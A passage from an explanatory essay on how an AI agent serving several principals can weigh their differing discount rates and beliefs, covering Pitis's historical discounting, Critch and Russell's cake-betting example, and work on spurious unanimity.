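Needing memory is therefore a minor drawback of consistency. A more serious one is that the principals' preferences on the first day determine every later decision. In the work-and-play example, the weight on work grows by a factor of 1.8 each day relative to the weight on play. After ten days it is 357 times as large, so someone who still enjoys play has almost no influence. Pitis considers this a strong argument against relying on dynamic consistency over long periods, especially if each time step stands for a new generation.

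Giving up consistency altogether doesn't help either. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) describes two types of decision maker that the economist Strotz identified in 1955. A *pre-committer* makes a plan at the start and keeps to it, as the agent with changing weights does. A *sophisticated* agent can't commit, so it looks for a plan it will still want to follow later. If tomorrow's choice between work and play doesn't depend on today's, the sophisticated agent's plan is to play every day.

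Pitis proposes two compromises. In *N-step commitment*, the agent keeps to its plan for N steps and then resets the weights, so it plays on one day in every N. In *historical discounting*, it mixes the inherited weights with fresh ones at every step:

new wᵢ = η × (old wᵢ × γᵢ/γ_G) + (1 − η) × fresh wᵢ

where η lies between 0 and 1. With γ_G = 0.9, an agent with η above 0.9 plays once and then works forever, while one with η below 0.6 plays forever.

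Historical discounting also lets an agent adapt when its tastes change. In one of Pitis's examples, the agent's taste shifts gradually over the first ten days, until it prefers to play one day in every ten. With η = 1, it never acts on the new taste. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the agent's preferences on the first day, this plan is worth 3.105, only 3% less than the best plan's 3.2. Historical discounting seems better than fixed resets because it avoids abrupt changes, but someone still has to choose η and so decide how much influence the past should have.

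Another option is to impose a common discount factor on all the principals, which makes a single Markovian reward possible again. Pitis asks whether there is an objectively correct discount factor but leaves the question open. Imposing a common factor replaces the principals' actual preferences with idealised ones, and the result depends on how the rewards are scaled. If the daily rewards stay at 0.5 for play and 0.3 for work, the best plan under any common discount factor is always to play, which was the worst plan by the original preferences. If the engineer instead uses a common factor of 0.9 and rescales play so that playing forever is still worth 1, the daily reward for play falls to 0.1 and the best plan is always to work. Neither the choice of discount factor nor Harsanyi's theorem determines which scale to use.

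### A cake of unknown colour

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of each plan. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what happens when principals disagree about these probabilities, using the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

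If the robot always divides the cake equally, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, it gives Bob the whole cake whatever the colour, and if her weight is above 2/3, it gives her the whole cake. Between these values it divides the cake equally. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two of these options tie, but even if the robot used the colour to break the tie, one principal would still expect at most 20.

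For a policy to be Pareto-optimal by the principals' own estimates, the robot has to multiply each starting weight by the probability that the principal assigned to what the robot has observed, given its actions:

current weight on principal i ∝ starting wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations)

It must also use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal. Suppose two principals start with equal weights, and an event occurs that one had given a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, which are rescaled to sum to 1, so the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A second such event, with the same probabilities, changes them to 0.9 and 0.1. When the principals share all their beliefs, their probabilities are always equal, so the weights stay fixed and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

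The calculation is the same as Bayes' rule, and the proof shows why. Because the robot can mix policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two principals' expectations, as with the driving routes. Critch and Russell treat the starting weights as the probabilities of an imaginary coin flip. With probability w₁, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, and with probability w₂, it works as Bob believes and only his counts. The robot never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how it landed. A policy that is optimal for this imaginary problem is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob.

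Changing weights therefore solve both problems. The principals can calculate at the start how the weights will change if their discount factors differ, but if their beliefs differ, the weights depend on what the agent observes. In that case, a principal who assigned zero probability to something that happens loses all influence permanently.

### Should better predictors get more say?

Critch (2017) presents the same result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* and admits that it is somewhat counterintuitive. It makes sense for a machine to trust the better predictor's forecasts, but this rule also gives that person's wishes more weight. Predicting well doesn't make someone's interests more important, and people with less education or poorer access to information would tend to lose influence.

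Critch defends the rule on the grounds that the principals would agree to it in advance, because any other arrangement would leave out a bet that both want to make. This defence works best when, as the theorem assumes, the principals know each other's beliefs, have had the chance to learn from each other and still disagree. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should want to learn from him before betting against him. Critch lists this exchange of information as an unsolved problem, along with misreported beliefs. Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement, since a policy that serves only Alice can satisfy it. The principals still have to bargain over the starting weights, and each may refuse an agreement that is worse for them than acting alone.

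Pitis raises a different objection, that settling bets is wasteful when the agent knows more than its principals. He directs it at a later version of the method by Desai, Critch and Russell, but it also applies to the cake example. If the robot has good evidence that red and green are equally likely, it expects the bet to give Alice and Bob 15 each and dividing the cake to give them 20 each. The bet looks good to both only because at least one of them is wrong. Whatever the colour, their combined value is 30 under the bet and 40 if they share.

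Pitis suggests trying to align the principals' probabilities, or evaluating every principal's utility with the agent's own probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem then applies again. Using the agent's probabilities is better if its information is better, but the principals have to trust it. An agent that overrides their beliefs also chooses policies that they expect to be worse.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

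Economists had already found the same conflict. Peitler and Schlag cite work by Mongin from the 1990s, which showed that when both tastes and beliefs differ, a group generally can't respect every unanimous preference and also maximise expected utility under a single set of beliefs. Later researchers have weakened either the unanimity or the expected utility requirement. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the problem to people who can't rank every pair of options. Utilities still combine as a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but respecting unanimity is even harder than earlier results suggested.

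One reply is that some unanimous preferences don't deserve respect. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) calls an agreement *spurious unanimity* if it arises only because people disagree about both what they want and what is likely. The bet on the cake is an example, since Alice and Bob each want the whole cake and expect to win it.

The paper therefore requires the group to respect unanimity only when people have the same tastes about the options. In its example, a reform is worth 30 to both Ann and Bob in a good state of the world and −70 in a bad one. Anyone more than 70% sure of the good state should support it. If Ann is 80% sure and Bob is 90% sure, they disagree about the odds but support the reform for the same reason, and the group should follow them. To guarantee this, the group considers a set of possible beliefs, which must draw on every combination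 of the individuals' beliefs.

Under this narrower principle, the robot can divide the cake equally, which seems right for an agent with good evidence about the colour. But Alice and Bob would each expect 20 instead of 27, and they might refuse to share a robot that won't take their bet. Critch and Russell are concerned with principals who can walk away, such as two nations that would otherwise race to build separate AI systems. An agreement has to attract such principals before anyone knows who is right.
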